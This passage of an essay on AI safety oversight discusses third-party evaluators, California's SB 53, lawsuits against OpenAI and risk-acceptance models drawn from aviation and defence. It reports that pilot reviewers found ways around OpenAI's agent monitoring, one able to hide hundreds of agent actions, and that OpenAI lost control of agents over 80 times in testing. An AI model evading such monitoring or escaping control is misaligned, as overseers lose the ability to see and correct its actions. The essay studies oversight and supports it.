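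These rules could discourage the kind of dissent that the NRC's procedure protects. OpenAI recently fired three safety employees, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during a safety project with outsiders. All three had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Even if OpenAI was right to fire them, their former colleagues may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor. The Business Times' *‘Time for trial and error is over’* reports that David Robinson, who had helped to draft OpenAI's safety framework, resigned and criticised the company's culture in The Atlantic, writing that "the time for trial and error is over".

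In an early external review, a three-week pilot that ended in August 2026, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research found several ways around OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents. One of these methods could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but that the reviewers had not verified this. The public received a broad summary of the 61-page report given to OpenAI.

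Reviewers can also agree with a conclusion but find weak reasoning behind it. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that the argument relied partly on a small staff survey, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It accepted the conclusion only because of other evidence, including its own tests. Anthropic was expected to revise the public report.

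METR still depends on the companies' goodwill. It acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that needing good relationships with them affected some of its decisions, including which redactions to contest. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. The companies also worry that evaluators could leak their secrets. This worry has some basis, since METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, though the key only gave access to public models.

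### What the law adds

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It requires developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days. It also protects employees who work on serious risks if they report a danger. The law follows the "trust but verify" principle in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025).

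SB 53 is weaker on verification. An earlier draft would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, argues that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so the state must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

The duty to report incidents mainly covers events that cause serious harm or show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, while pilots in the aviation system report small mistakes that harmed nobody. According to California's complaint against OpenAI, the company told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If other developers have had similar experiences, a confidential system could have pooled hundreds of cases.

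*Trust but Verify*, a November report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, by Ziosi and twelve colleagues (2026), advises California on putting the law into practice. They list choices the state still has to make, such as how detailed a company's framework must be and how officials should sort incident reports. They also think California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, but New York's law doesn't take effect until January 2027. People with expertise in this area are scarce and move between the companies and their overseers. Since working on the report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another the California emergency office, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

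The first big test in court relies on older laws. California accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant per violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each defendant would owe only $200,000, but the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and to obey court orders about its future conduct. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes the attorney general's office as calling the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". No court has ruled on the claims.

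### Who may accept the risk?

After the Nimrod Review, the Ministry of Defence set up the Military Aviation Authority and made named commanders, called duty holders, personally answerable for risks to life in the aircraft they operate. If a risk is too great for one duty holder to accept, they must refer it to a more senior one. This makes clear who decided to accept a risk, which had been hard to establish for the Nimrod, but it does not make estimates of the risk more accurate.

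OpenAI's new guidelines propose vetoes that would let a single senior reviewer stop a training run, whereas its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 let the company's leaders approve or reject the safety advisers' recommendations. But everyone with a veto would work for OpenAI, so people outside the company whose systems its agents might attack would have no veto. METR can tell the public that Anthropic has misjudged a risk, but it cannot stop a release. By contrast, a British offshore operator cannot run a platform until a government regulator accepts its safety case.

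Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes OpenAI's view that whether to let AI improve itself without human direction must depend partly on "informed democratic choices". In September, Florida's attorney general asked a court to make a similar choice by halting the development of ChatGPT until third parties had approved its safeguards. Even if a judge granted that request, someone would still have to decide which safeguards were good enough.
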